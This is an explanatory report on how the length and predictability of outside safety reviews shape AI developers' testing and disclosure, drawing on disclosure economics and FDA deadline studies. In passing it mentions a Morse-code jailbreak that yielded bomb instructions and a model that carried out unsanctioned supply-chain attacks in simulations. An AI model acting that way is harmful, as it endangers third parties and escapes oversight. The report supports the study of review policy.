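# How the length of safety reviews affects what AI developers test and disclose

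## What a review window is, and what developers decide under it

A review window is the time between when a reviewer receives a product or filing and when its developer may proceed. Drug regulators, merger authorities and software security researchers have worked with such windows for decades. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have begun to offer outside reviewers a similar window before release, often lasting days. It is an open question whether the window's length, and how well a developer can predict it, changes the developer's candor, which here means running tests that may bring bad news and reporting the results fully and promptly.

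The developer's candor matters so much because the developer knows its model best. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) says that AI laboratories understand what their models can do "weeks or months" before the institutions that would have to defend against misuse. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is premised on this imbalance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a division of labor in which companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and government bodies check it. A reviewer with one week depends heavily on what the company chose to find out beforehand and share.

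### Dangerous-capability evaluations and the people who run them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or by acting outside human control. The cheapest kind is a set of questions whose answers a computer marks against an expert's rubric. In an agent evaluation, the tester gives the model tools and a long task, such as breaking into a simulated computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Specialists may also probe the model by hand (red teaming). Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, uses all of these methods. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, automated tests alone cannot support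 strong claims, and uplift studies take too long to run in every area of concern.

A test score measures what the tester got the model to do, which may be less than the model can do. Trying to bring out a model's abilities is called elicitation. A tester can reword the prompts, change the sampling settings, train the model further on the subject, get around its safeguards, or build software that lets it use the internet and try again. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester stopped too soon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that consistently produced bomb-making instructions when the request was in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. It concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

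Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators with three weeks or less to elicit a model's capabilities usually cannot design new methods, build software suited to the model or rerun failed tests. As a result, they catch the obvious problems but may miss the rest. This is plausible, but the paper is a taxonomy drawn from published reports and expert discussions. It does not compare a one-week test with an eight-week test of the same model.

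The developer runs its own tests and can start them during training, long before anyone outside has access. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, which spares it part of the elicitation work. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do so in May 2026.

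CAISI cannot make anyone take part. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out that a company that discovers a dangerous capability could legally decline to submit the model and release it anyway. CAISI's political independence is also in some doubt, because its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

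Private groups test models too, at the developers' invitation. METR, a US nonprofit, is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for deception and signs that a model is pursuing hidden aims.

### How a result reaches the public

The developer controls most of the process by which outside test results become public. An outside tester gets access to the model under an agreement, runs its tests and reports to the developer, which may strengthen the model's safeguards in response. The developer then writes the system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and normally publishes it at release. The developer largely decides how much of the outside work to include.

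Some reviewers also publish their own findings. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. But *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that the White House directed CAISI in June 2026 to stop releasing public reports on its evaluations of advanced models. If CAISI is a model's only outside reviewer, the system card may be the only public record of the review.

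### The developer's four choices

The developer first has to decide whether to test at all. A company that never runs an uplift study on pathogens has no result to hide and no transcript for a reviewer to request.

A developer that tests its model also decides how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities. Two companies can report the same low score, one after an afternoon of prompting and the other after a month of further training and custom software. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the full internal reports and transcripts, which would help them tell a real limit in the model from a weak test. Without those, outsiders have to rely on the developer's word about how hard it tried.

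Developers also decide what to report. A developer can publish only the scores it obtained with safeguards switched on, which makes the model look safer than it will be once somebody finds a way around those safeguards. As a partial remedy, METR obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement has some value because a false statement would be a lie, while an omission is easier to excuse, but it does not give METR the results themselves.

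Finally, developers decide when to submit a model, or whether to submit it at all. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A developer that is willing to submit still has to choose between submitting late, which leaves reviewers little time, and submitting early, when the version they test may differ from the one it releases.

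Outsiders can count days of access and check whether a system card mentions a particular test, but they can rarely tell which tests developers didn't run. Evidence on candor will therefore cover reporting and timing more than testing, and a rule that improved both reporting and timing could still leave developers testing less.

### Length, predictability and the price of bad news

People who object to long reviews may mean any of several things, one of which is average length. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that some testers had about a week.

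A review window can be fixed or uncertain. The developer knows the length of a fixed window in advance, and it does not change with what anyone finds. In an uncertain window, the developer cannot predict when it submits how long the review will take. In December 2026 six companies pledged to the White House that they would hire external auditors by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, but a company that chose to hold a model back until its auditor reported would be in an uncertain window.

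The remaining complaint is that if the length of the window depends on results, a developer that discloses bad news gets a longer review. The tiered pilot scheme that UK AISI described in 2024 comes close to this. It starts with a light, automated round that takes one to two weeks, including the write-up. Concerning or surprising results lead to a standard round, with another one to two weeks of testing, and worrying results there can lead to a third round of several weeks. If the rounds run one after another, the process takes at most two weeks for a model that raises no concern and more than a month for one that raises serious concern. The institute's own findings trigger the further rounds, and the developer has no duty to wait. Still, a developer that handed over alarming internal results on the first day could reasonably expect the longer process.

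A line of algebra keeps these properties apart. Write the window as

W = L + bD + u

Here L is the length of the review when the developer discloses nothing bad, D is the amount of bad news it discloses, b is the number of days each unit of bad news adds, and u is a random part of the length, zero on average, that the developer cannot foresee. Both b and u are zero in a fixed window, while b is positive in a result-dependent window.

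If each day of delay costs the developer an amount c, disclosing D costs it cbD in expected delay. This cost doesn't depend on L, so cutting a review from eight weeks to four doesn't by itself make disclosure cheaper. L does affect whether the developer submits voluntarily. It also affects how much the reviewer can discover unaided, and therefore whether concealment is worth trying. The random part u harms the developer when a missed launch date costs more than an early finish saves. This analysis assumes that every day of delay costs the same, which is doubtful in a race between competitors, but it shows why making reviews shorter and making them more predictable are different reforms.

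Ball and Frazier want predictability, so they propose a specific, time-bound period of CAISI testing, two or three weeks before general release. They expect laboratories to accept it because the alternatives are a mandatory regime or blame for an incident they could have flagged. They discuss why a developer would submit to testing, but they don't address whether a developer inside such a window would say more about what it had found.

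### Clocks, and what happens when they run out

The effect of a review window depends on whom it binds. A shot clock sets a deadline for the reviewer and specifies the consequence of missing it. A minimum wait binds the developer, which may not proceed until the period ends unless the reviewer releases it early. An embargo binds the finder of a flaw, who agrees not to publish for a period so that the software maker can repair it. Depending on the rule, 30 days can hurry a reviewer, hold back a developer or put pressure on a software maker. The 30-day limit in the June 2026 US executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does none of these things, because it only caps early government access under a voluntary scheme.

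In merger control and drug approval, the clock normally starts with a complete filing, so the reviewer can reject an incomplete one. An embargo starts when the finder tells the maker about the flaw. Some clocks can also be paused, usually because information is missing or wrong, which lawyers call tolling. The European Commission, for example, can suspend its merger deadlines when a company fails to supply information that the Commission has formally demanded. Tolling protects the reviewer from a company that runs down the clock by withholding information, but it can also make the length of a seemingly fixed window uncertain.

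AI safety reviews have no agreed standard for a complete submission. A tester may receive an early version of the model, a version with its safeguards still on, or the final version without the developer's own results. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during 20 business days. If the review window starts at first access, it could end while testers still have a version that the developer doesn't intend to release.

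A review window's default is what happens when time runs out. Under deemed clearance, which EU merger law uses, the applicant may proceed if the reviewer misses the deadline. A US drug application that passes its target date stays unapproved until the regulator decides. When an embargo on a software vulnerability ends, the person who found it may publish whether or not a fix exists. US AI testing has no default because the developer can release the model at any time.

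| Field | Who is under time pressure | Who may block the product | Who holds the private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval (US) | The regulator, which works to target dates; the company, which cannot sell while it waits | The regulator | The company, which ran the trials |
| Merger control | The authority, once the filing is complete; the merging companies, whose deal may lapse | The European Commission in the EU; a court, at an agency's request, in the US | The merging companies |
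| Vulnerability disclosure | The software maker, until the embargo ends | Nobody | The finder, about the flaw; the maker, about its code and the repair |
| AI review (US) | The outside testers; the developer, which wants to release | Nobody except the developer | The developer |

In AI review, as in drug approval and merger control, the company under review holds the information, which is the best reason to look to those fields for evidence. The comparison is weaker on the power to block. A drug company cannot sell its drug during the review, and merging companies that have to file cannot close their deal, so both must keep talking to the reviewer. An AI developer in the US can leave the review and still release its product. Vulnerability disclosure is closer to AI review in that nobody can block the product, but there an outsider reports the problem and a deadline pushes the company to act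 on it.

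## What economic models and laboratory experiments predict

Economists studied disclosure long before AI safety reviews existed, mostly by modeling when a seller will admit a product's faults to a buyer. In these models, a seller who admits a fault loses sales or has to cut the price, whereas a developer that reports a danger to an AI reviewer may be delayed by weeks. The models are still useful because in both situations one side can test the product, the other has to judge it, and the results can hurt the side that holds them.

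### Why silence ought to give a developer away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that economists call unraveling. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives a short version. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience concludes that a silent firm does not have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on.

Suppose every developer knows its model's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and all scores are equally common. If nobody publishes, a reviewer can only assume the average, 50. Every developer with a score below 50 then gains by publishing. The remaining developers average 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish as well. That raises the average of the rest to 87.5. This continues until only the developer with the worst possible score is silent, and the reviewer can infer that score from its silence.

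If AI reviews worked like this, a duty to disclose would be unnecessary. Basing the length of a review on the results would also do little harm, because a sensible reviewer would give the longest review to a developer that reported nothing. A developer with moderately bad results would therefore shorten its wait by reporting them.

The argument holds only if developers can prove their scores at no cost, reviewers know that the scores exist and assume the worst when they don't see them, and everyone agrees on what counts as bad news. *Silence is Safest* is about cases where people don't agree on what is bad news, in which a firm that is unsure what its audience wants may prefer to keep quiet. AI developers face a form of this problem, since a high score on a test of hacking skill may attract computer security customers but alarm the model's reviewers.

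### When nobody can tell whether the developer looked

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move the company's share price without changing its future earnings. Later economists took up the explanation that investors don't know whether a silent manager has any news, so they have to treat a manager who is hiding something the same as one who has nothing to disclose.

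Go back to the risk scale and suppose that some developers, picked at random, have not tested their models. Let x be the risk a reviewer assumes when a developer is silent. A developer that has tested will publish a score below x and hide a score above it. For the reviewer's assumption to be right on average, x must equal the average risk of the whole silent group, which mixes untested models (averaging 50) with models whose developers are hiding something. If u is the untested share, the answer is

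x = 100 / (1 + √u)

When half the developers have not tested, x is about 59, and 41% of the developers that have tested withhold their results. When 10% have not tested, 24% of the others withhold theirs. When only 1% have not tested, 9% of the others still do, so about nine developers withhold a result for every one that has none.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies this model to product safety. Firms that know their product is dangerous stay silent and "ride on the coattails" of firms that know nothing, because buyers can't tell the two apart. The ignorant firms want to prove that they know nothing, since buyers assume their products are more dangerous than they are, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify that a firm never ran a test. They think a government might find out, because it can issue subpoenas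 and compel testimony under oath, but an AI tester that works by agreement with the developer has neither power.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) considers the case in which testing costs nothing. A developer that can test for free will have trouble persuading anyone that it didn't, so the unraveling argument applies again, and outsiders will take silence as a sign of bad results. An automated set of biology questions comes close to this case. An uplift study with human volunteers is slow and expensive, so a developer can believably say that it never ran one. We would therefore expect developers to disclose more about cheap tests than about expensive ones, even though the expensive ones are often better measures of real danger.

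### What people make of silence in experiments

Everything so far assumes that the audience reasons correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption in the laboratory with a simple game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it or keep quiet. A receiver then acted on what the sender had revealed, or on the sender's silence. The experimenters also asked players what they believed, which let them tell whether a sender who kept quiet was making a mistake or correctly guessing that the receiver was gullible.

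Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so they disclosed much less than Grossman and Milgrom would predict. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers judged silence too favorably unless they got repeated feedback. Senders therefore have a reason to conceal information that is separate from Dye's, because they can benefit from silence even when they plainly have information if receivers don't penalize silence enough.

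*Mind The (Information) Gap* reports six further experiments on consumers reading what marketers tell them. Participants failed to distinguish information missing by accident from information left out on purpose. When they did notice a deliberate omission, they still made charitable guesses about it.

How well these results apply to AI depends on who is reading the disclosure. A customer skimming a system card is much like the people in these experiments. A professional evaluator is presumably warier and sees submissions from more than one developer. But in the laboratory, it was feedback that corrected receivers' overly generous guesses about what was withheld, and evaluators may get little feedback. If a developer leaves out a bad result and nothing goes wrong, nobody tells the evaluator. In a VoxEU column, the experimenters concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what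 nondisclosure means. For AI, that could be as simple as a fixed list of tests with a blank space beside each one the developer did not report.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A disclosure requirement is meant to stop developers from hiding bad test results, but a developer can comply with it by not running tests, since it then has no results to disclose.

This effect can be strong enough to remove the whole benefit of testing. Suppose half the developers have not tested, and a developer loses one unit of profit for each point on the risk scale that others attribute to its model. When disclosure is voluntary, others rate an untested model at 59. A developer that tests can publish a good score, or withhold a bad one and be rated 59, so its average rating is 41 and testing is worth about 17 units of profit. When disclosure is mandatory, others believe a developer that says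 it has not tested, and they rate its model at 50. Tested models also average 50, so testing no longer raises expected profit.

In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, testing still has some value to a firm that must disclose the results, because knowing its product's risk helps it set a better price. But testing is always worth less to the firm than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Either regime can be better for society, and the two economists could not find a simple condition that determines which. The advantage of voluntary disclosure is that more firms test and buyers learn about the good results.

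The model leaves out two features of AI. First, the product's risk in the model is fixed, so testing can reveal it but nobody can reduce it. An AI developer can often reduce a danger once it knows about it, so even a test whose result stays secret may do some good. Second, the victims in the model are the customers, who buy less when they fear harm. A victim of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, so staying silent loses the developer fewer sales than the model predicts.

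An earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), more firmly favors requiring sellers to disclose what they know. In its model, people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, because some of what they learn only helps them get a better deal. Buyers may need the freedom to stay silent, since they would otherwise not bother to discover something valuable. An AI developer is a seller, and its tests are useful discovery rather than wasteful bargaining only if it acts on the results. A dangerous-capability evaluation is useful mainly because the developer can act on what it finds.

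A regulator could try to avoid this problem by also requiring the tests. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be compulsory if the government can perfectly control how much firms find out, but they doubt that it can. They point out that US rules make bicycle manufacturers test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or measure how toxic the smoke is. A required dangerous-capability evaluation would have the same weakness, because specifying how much effort the developer must put into eliciting the capability is much harder than naming the test.

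In Polinsky and Shavell's model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does. Customers know they will be compensated, so they stop caring about the firm's test results, but the firm still wants to know the risk because it will pay for the harm. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, the trade-off between disclosure and testing returns. The equivalence requires that the firm can pay, which is doubtful for the worst harms people fear from AI. It also accounts only for customers' reactions. If disclosure sets off a longer review, even a fully liable developer has a reason to withhold its results.

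Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modeled a firm that faces a fine if an inspector catches it concealing results. In this model, stricter enforcement reduced selective reporting but also reduced the search for information. According to a University of Nottingham summary (2019), the best policy may leave some information concealed, and the best fine may be below the maximum, even though large fines save money on inspections.

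Penalties for hiding information can even reduce disclosure among sellers who already have it. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if caught hiding an estimate. In the model, sellers disclose less when damages are higher or detection is more likely. A buyer who expects compensation will pay more when the seller stays silent, which makes silence more attractive. This depends on the money going to the buyer, so a fine paid to the government should not have the same effect.

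### When to stop looking

In these models a firm either tests or doesn't, but real developers decide how long to keep testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models that decision with drug approval in mind. A company pays for research that gradually reveals whether its product is good, and at each moment it can continue, apply for approval or give up. The company wants approval whether or not the product is good. The evaluator wants to approve only good products and pays nothing for the research.

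If an evaluator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 9 from approving a bad one, and must decide immediately, it will approve once the chance that the product is good reaches 90%. A company that can apply only once will therefore stop its research as soon as the evidence reaches that threshold. If the evaluator can instead send the company back for more research as often as it likes, it will hold out for more than 90%, because the company pays for the research. Since approval now requires more research, the company gives up sooner when early results are discouraging. The evaluator therefore gets more evidence about products that are doing well but less about those that are doing badly.

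Henry and Ottaviani found that both sides do better if the evaluator commits in advance to a standard somewhat below the one it would otherwise hold out for. The company then persists longer after bad news. This supports making the standard of evidence in AI reviews predictable. In the model, the evaluator promises to accept a set amount of evidence, however long the research takes. A shot clock instead sets a date for the decision and leaves the standard open, so a reviewer could commit to a date without committing to a standard, or the reverse.

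The model also assumes that research results are public. Henry and Ottaviani note that private results would make no difference if the company could prove them and the evaluator could see how long the research had lasted, but AI reviewers usually cannot see how long it lasted. In the model, a company that gives up has no product to sell, whereas a US developer that abandons an outside review can still release its AI model. A reviewer who demands one more round of tests may therefore lose the developer's cooperation without keeping the AI model off the market.

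*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2026) models an expert who investigates in private and chooses how thorough to be. The audience starts out thinking there is a 25% chance of good news, and the expert can prove only that the chance is at least 50%. She gets a reward if the audience's belief reaches 40%, and three times as much if it reaches 80%. If the audience could watch her work, she would pick a test whose good result put the chance at 80%. Since it can't, she would be tempted to substitute a slightly weaker test that gives a good result more often and supports the same proof. The audience knows this and takes her proof to mean a 50% chance and no more, so she runs a test whose good result puts the chance at exactly 50%.

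The audience learns everything the expert discovered, but she didn't try to discover very much. AI developers may likewise do too little elicitation, even if nobody hides anything, because a developer that can earn a clean report with a modest test will run only a modest test. Escudé also found that the expert does better when she can prove more. If she can certify a 90% chance, she runs the more demanding test and earns more.

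DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) reached a compatible conclusion in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, which studies sellers who choose their own certification tests. Simple pass/fail tests tend to dominate the market, and a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. Both papers suggest that a reviewer influences the developer's own testing largely through what it will accept as proof.

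### A worked example with delay

None of these models includes a review window. The following hypothetical example adds one, with round figures to make the arithmetic easy.

If a day of delay costs a developer $20 million and disclosing a danger lengthens its review by 30 days, disclosure costs $600 million. The developer could instead repair the danger without disclosing it, with a 20% chance that somebody finds out. Disclosure saves the developer money only if the expected penalty for concealment exceeds $600 million, which requires a penalty of more than $3 billion.

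The developer also has to decide whether to test in the first place. The test costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of finding a danger. Finding and fixing one is worth $200 million to the developer, say in lawsuits it avoids. In a fixed window, the test is worth

0.1 × $200m − $5m = +$15m

and the developer runs it. If it must disclose every result, and a danger adds 30 days, the test is worth

0.1 × ($200m − $600m) − $5m = −$45m

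and the developer does not run it. The break-even extension is 7.5 days. Anything longer makes ignorance the better choice.

No penalty, however large, solves this, because the developer can always avoid it by not testing. The table compares the 30-day extension with a five-day one.

| Penalty if caught concealing | If disclosing a danger adds 30 days | If disclosing a danger adds 5 days |
|---|---|---|
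| Under $500 million | Tests, conceals | Tests, conceals |
| $500 million to $750 million | Tests, conceals | Tests, discloses |
| $750 million to $3 billion | Does not test | Tests, discloses |
| Over $3 billion | Does not test | Tests, discloses |

With the 30-day extension, no penalty, however large, leads the developer to both test and disclose. Raising the penalty from $700 million to $4 billion makes things worse, because a developer that had been finding dangers and fixing them in secret stops looking for them. Dahm and colleagues described the same conflict without the days of delay. With the five-day extension, a penalty of a little over $500 million is enough to make the developer test and disclose.

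In this model, making the review's length depend on the test result discourages testing, but uncertainty about the length alone does not. Suppose the review may end on any day between day 10 and day 70, regardless of what the developer reports. The developer faces the same uncertainty whether or not it tests, so the test is still worth $15 million and disclosing the result doesn't prolong the review. Now suppose the reviewer announces in advance that every disclosed danger will add exactly 30 days. The developer can calculate exactly how disclosure would affect the review, and it doesn't test.

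This result depends partly on the reviewer adding 30 days even for a danger that the developer has already fixed. If the reviewer added time only for unfixed dangers, a developer could test for a danger, fix it and report it without losing anything. The result also assumes that the developer gains only $200 million from fixing a danger. If the developer stood to lose $700 million from an accident, the test would be worth $5 million despite the extension.

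The example also assumes that the reviewer never finds anything itself. Suppose it might, and that a danger it finds adds 60 days because the repair starts late. A developer that skipped the test then loses $1 billion whenever the reviewer finds a danger, because the delay costs $1.2 billion and the repair is worth $200 million. There is a danger in one case out of ten, so skipping the test costs an average of $100 million times the reviewer's chance of finding a danger when there is one. Testing and disclosing costs $45 million, so the developer tests if that chance is better than 45%.

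A reviewer's chance of finding a problem depends on the length of the window. Ball and Frazier's two or three weeks of testing might be appealingly predictable but too short to deter a developer from skipping its own tests. How much the reviewer's chance improves with time is an empirical question, and it affects this result more than the dollar figures do.

### What unpredictability adds

In the example so far, every day of delay costs the developer the same amount. If the developer has instead booked its launch for day 40, it gains nothing from earlier clearance. A review that is equally likely to end on day 25 or day 55 then has a 50% chance of delaying the launch by 15 days. At $20 million a day, that is an average loss of $150 million compared with a review certain to take 40 days.

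Developers bear that loss whether their results are good or bad, so it shouldn't affect what they disclose. But it does give them a reason to skip a voluntary review. This is a serious problem, because a developer's openness doesn't help a reviewer who never sees the model.

The effect on disclosure is different if reporting a danger makes the window unpredictable. Suppose a developer with nothing to report always gets 40 days, while one that reports a danger is equally likely to get 25 or 55. The average wait is the same, so the extension b in the earlier formula is zero. But disclosure now costs $150 million, which reduces the value of the test to 0.1 × ($200m − $150m) − $5m = 0. This case may well be more realistic, since reviewers who hear something alarming can seldom say how long they will need to understand it. A reviewer could help by announcing a short extension of known length for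 any disclosed danger.

Risk aversion has the same effect. A developer that has to show investors a released product by the end of the quarter will accept a review that takes several days longer on average if it rules out a very late finish. Large companies with other income should care less about delays, so an uncertain review length may burden smaller laboratories most.

The effects of racing are harder to predict. Suppose a rival will launch on day 45, and whichever company launches second loses $1 billion in customers. A developer with a 40-day window launches first if it discloses nothing. If disclosure adds 30 days, the developer loses $600 million from the delay and $1 billion from launching second, or $1.6 billion in total. Cutting the extension to ten days lowers the total only to $1.2 billion, because the developer still launches second. Modest reforms to the window would therefore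 do little to encourage disclosure in a close race. A wait that applied equally to both companies would do more, provided that neither could shorten its own by withholding information.

A race can also lead the developer that is behind to prefer an unpredictable review. For example, with a fixed window of 50 days it is certain to lose to its rival, but with a window that ends on either day 35 or day 65 it has an even chance of winning. Some developers that complain about unpredictable reviews may therefore be ahead in the race.

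### What deemed clearance does to the filing

A deadline on the reviewer prevents bad results from lengthening the review if the developer may proceed on day 10 whatever happens. But most such deadlines let the reviewer object before time runs out or open a longer investigation. Under those deadlines, the developer gains if the reviewer fails to find a problem in time, and it has some control over whether that happens.

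To extend the invented example, suppose evidence of a danger sits in one of 1,000 test transcripts, and the reviewer can read 50 a day for ten days. The reviewer has an even chance of finding the evidence. If the developer adds 1,000 harmless transcripts, the chance drops to one in four. If discovery would cost the developer $600 million, the padding reduces its expected loss by $150 million. Handing over only the original 1,000 transcripts at the end of day five has the same effect, and in both cases the developer can truthfully say that it disclosed everything.

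Burying the reviewer in material is profitable because the release goes ahead by default when the review period ends. If the developer had to wait until the reviewer had read the whole file, doubling its length would add 20 days and cost $400 million, so the developer would have a strong reason to send a short, well-organized file early. The tactic is also much harder to use against a reviewer that has good software for sorting transcripts or can make the developer point out its worst results. A reviewer with no power to object or extend the review would give the developer no reason to bury anything, but it would also have little influence over the release.

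OpenAI has proposed deemed clearance for AI models, so the details matter in practice. Tolling (pausing the clock) and starting the clock only when a filing is complete both counter late filing, and a required summary of the most serious findings would counter excessive bulk. But the reviewer decides what counts as complete. An overworked reviewer near a deadline can gain time by finding a gap in the file, most likely in the pages where the developer has described a problem. The length of the review would then depend again on what the developer's tests found, which the rule was supposed to prevent. A deadline on the company that has to repair the product, as in Arora, Telang and Xu's model of software vulnerabilities, avoids this difficulty because it puts no time pressure on the reviewer.

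## Drug approval deadlines: statistical studies of timing and safety

Drug approval offers a long record of what happens when lawmakers put a safety reviewer under a deadline. In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) set goals for how quickly it should finish. Approval dates and later safety warnings are public, so researchers could compare drugs the FDA approved just before a goal date with those it approved at other times. They still disagree about what the comparison shows.

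### The bargain of 1992

Under PDUFA, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on staff, and in return the FDA aims to finish its reviews by set dates. According to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007), the original goal was for the FDA, by 1997, to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority drugs treat a disease that has no satisfactory therapy, or improve significantly on products already sold. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, the goal for standard drugs fell to 10 months, phased in by 2002, and the priority goal stayed at six.

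The FDA can meet its PDUFA goal date by either approving or rejecting a drug. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, told reporters in 2008 that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could deny approval if it had any question about safety, according to CTV News. The agency can also extend the goal date when a company submits major new data. If the FDA misses the date, the drug is not automatically approved.

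*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that an FDA that kept missing its goals could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff, because Congress has to renew the fee program every five years. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA called the deadlines "guidelines" that managers may miss. Both descriptions are fair, since the agency can be late with one drug in ten and still meet its target. But a drug that is already late can no longer count toward the target, so the pressure to finish it drops as soon as the deadline passes. This sudden drop allows researchers to study the deadline's effect.

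Drug reviews have become shorter and their length more predictable since 1992. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports a median review time of 26.6 months before PDUFA and 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of reviews, shrank from 23.6 months to 4.1. Some of the remaining spread presumably comes from drugs that the FDA first rejected, so a company with bad results can still expect a longer wait than one with good results.

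The deadlines may not be what sped up reviews, because the same law paid for more reviewers. Employment in the FDA's drug center rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews got 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005) estimated that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and that PDUFA caused about two-thirds of the decline, mostly in its first five years. These findings are compatible if the law worked largely through hiring. An AI testing body that received a deadline and no new staff shouldn't expect the same result, and more staff would do little to speed up an uplift study.

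### Approvals move with the deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his coauthors Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of the deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used data on new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2005. They studied timing with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that the FDA approves a drug in a given month if it hasn't already done so. Without a deadline, that chance should rise and fall smoothly, but they found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines.

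The 2012 study extended the data to 1,034 drugs approved through 2008 and gives month-by-month estimates. The table shows some of these estimates for standard drugs. Each compares the chance of approval in that month with a common baseline, after adjusting for staffing levels, the year of submission and which large company applied.

| Months since submission | No deadline (before 1993) | 12-month deadline (1993–1997) | 10-month deadline (after 1997) |
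|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When Congress moved the deadline from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved too. Characteristics of the drugs themselves are unlikely to explain this shift. Priority drugs follow the same pattern. After 1992, the chance of approval was eight times higher in month six than in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, approvals were unusually rare in month six. The fall after the 10-month deadline is less clear, because the difference between month 10 and the two months after it is not statistically significant.

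The FDA has not really disputed that approvals cluster near deadlines. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. He was criticizing the study, because his claim would make near-deadline approval normal. In Carpenter's data, only 88 of 314 drugs (28%) were approved that close to the deadline. The two sides may have measured time from different dates. Carpenter counted from the first submission, but a company that resubmits a rejected application gets a new deadline.

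### The dispute over safety

In the 2008 study, drugs approved near the deadline were also more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons, to need label changes or to undergo manufacturing revisions (Harvard News Office, 2008). Between 1993 and 2005, 14% of them later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant a safety withdrawal or a new black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label. The near-deadline approvals included the painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, withdrawn in 2000 over liver damage.

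The FDA said that it could not reproduce the numbers and that its own records of approval times differed. In July 2008 Carpenter published corrected figures, a 151-page memo and his raw data. He admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. After the corrections, the rates were 15% for the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% for the 226 others, KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

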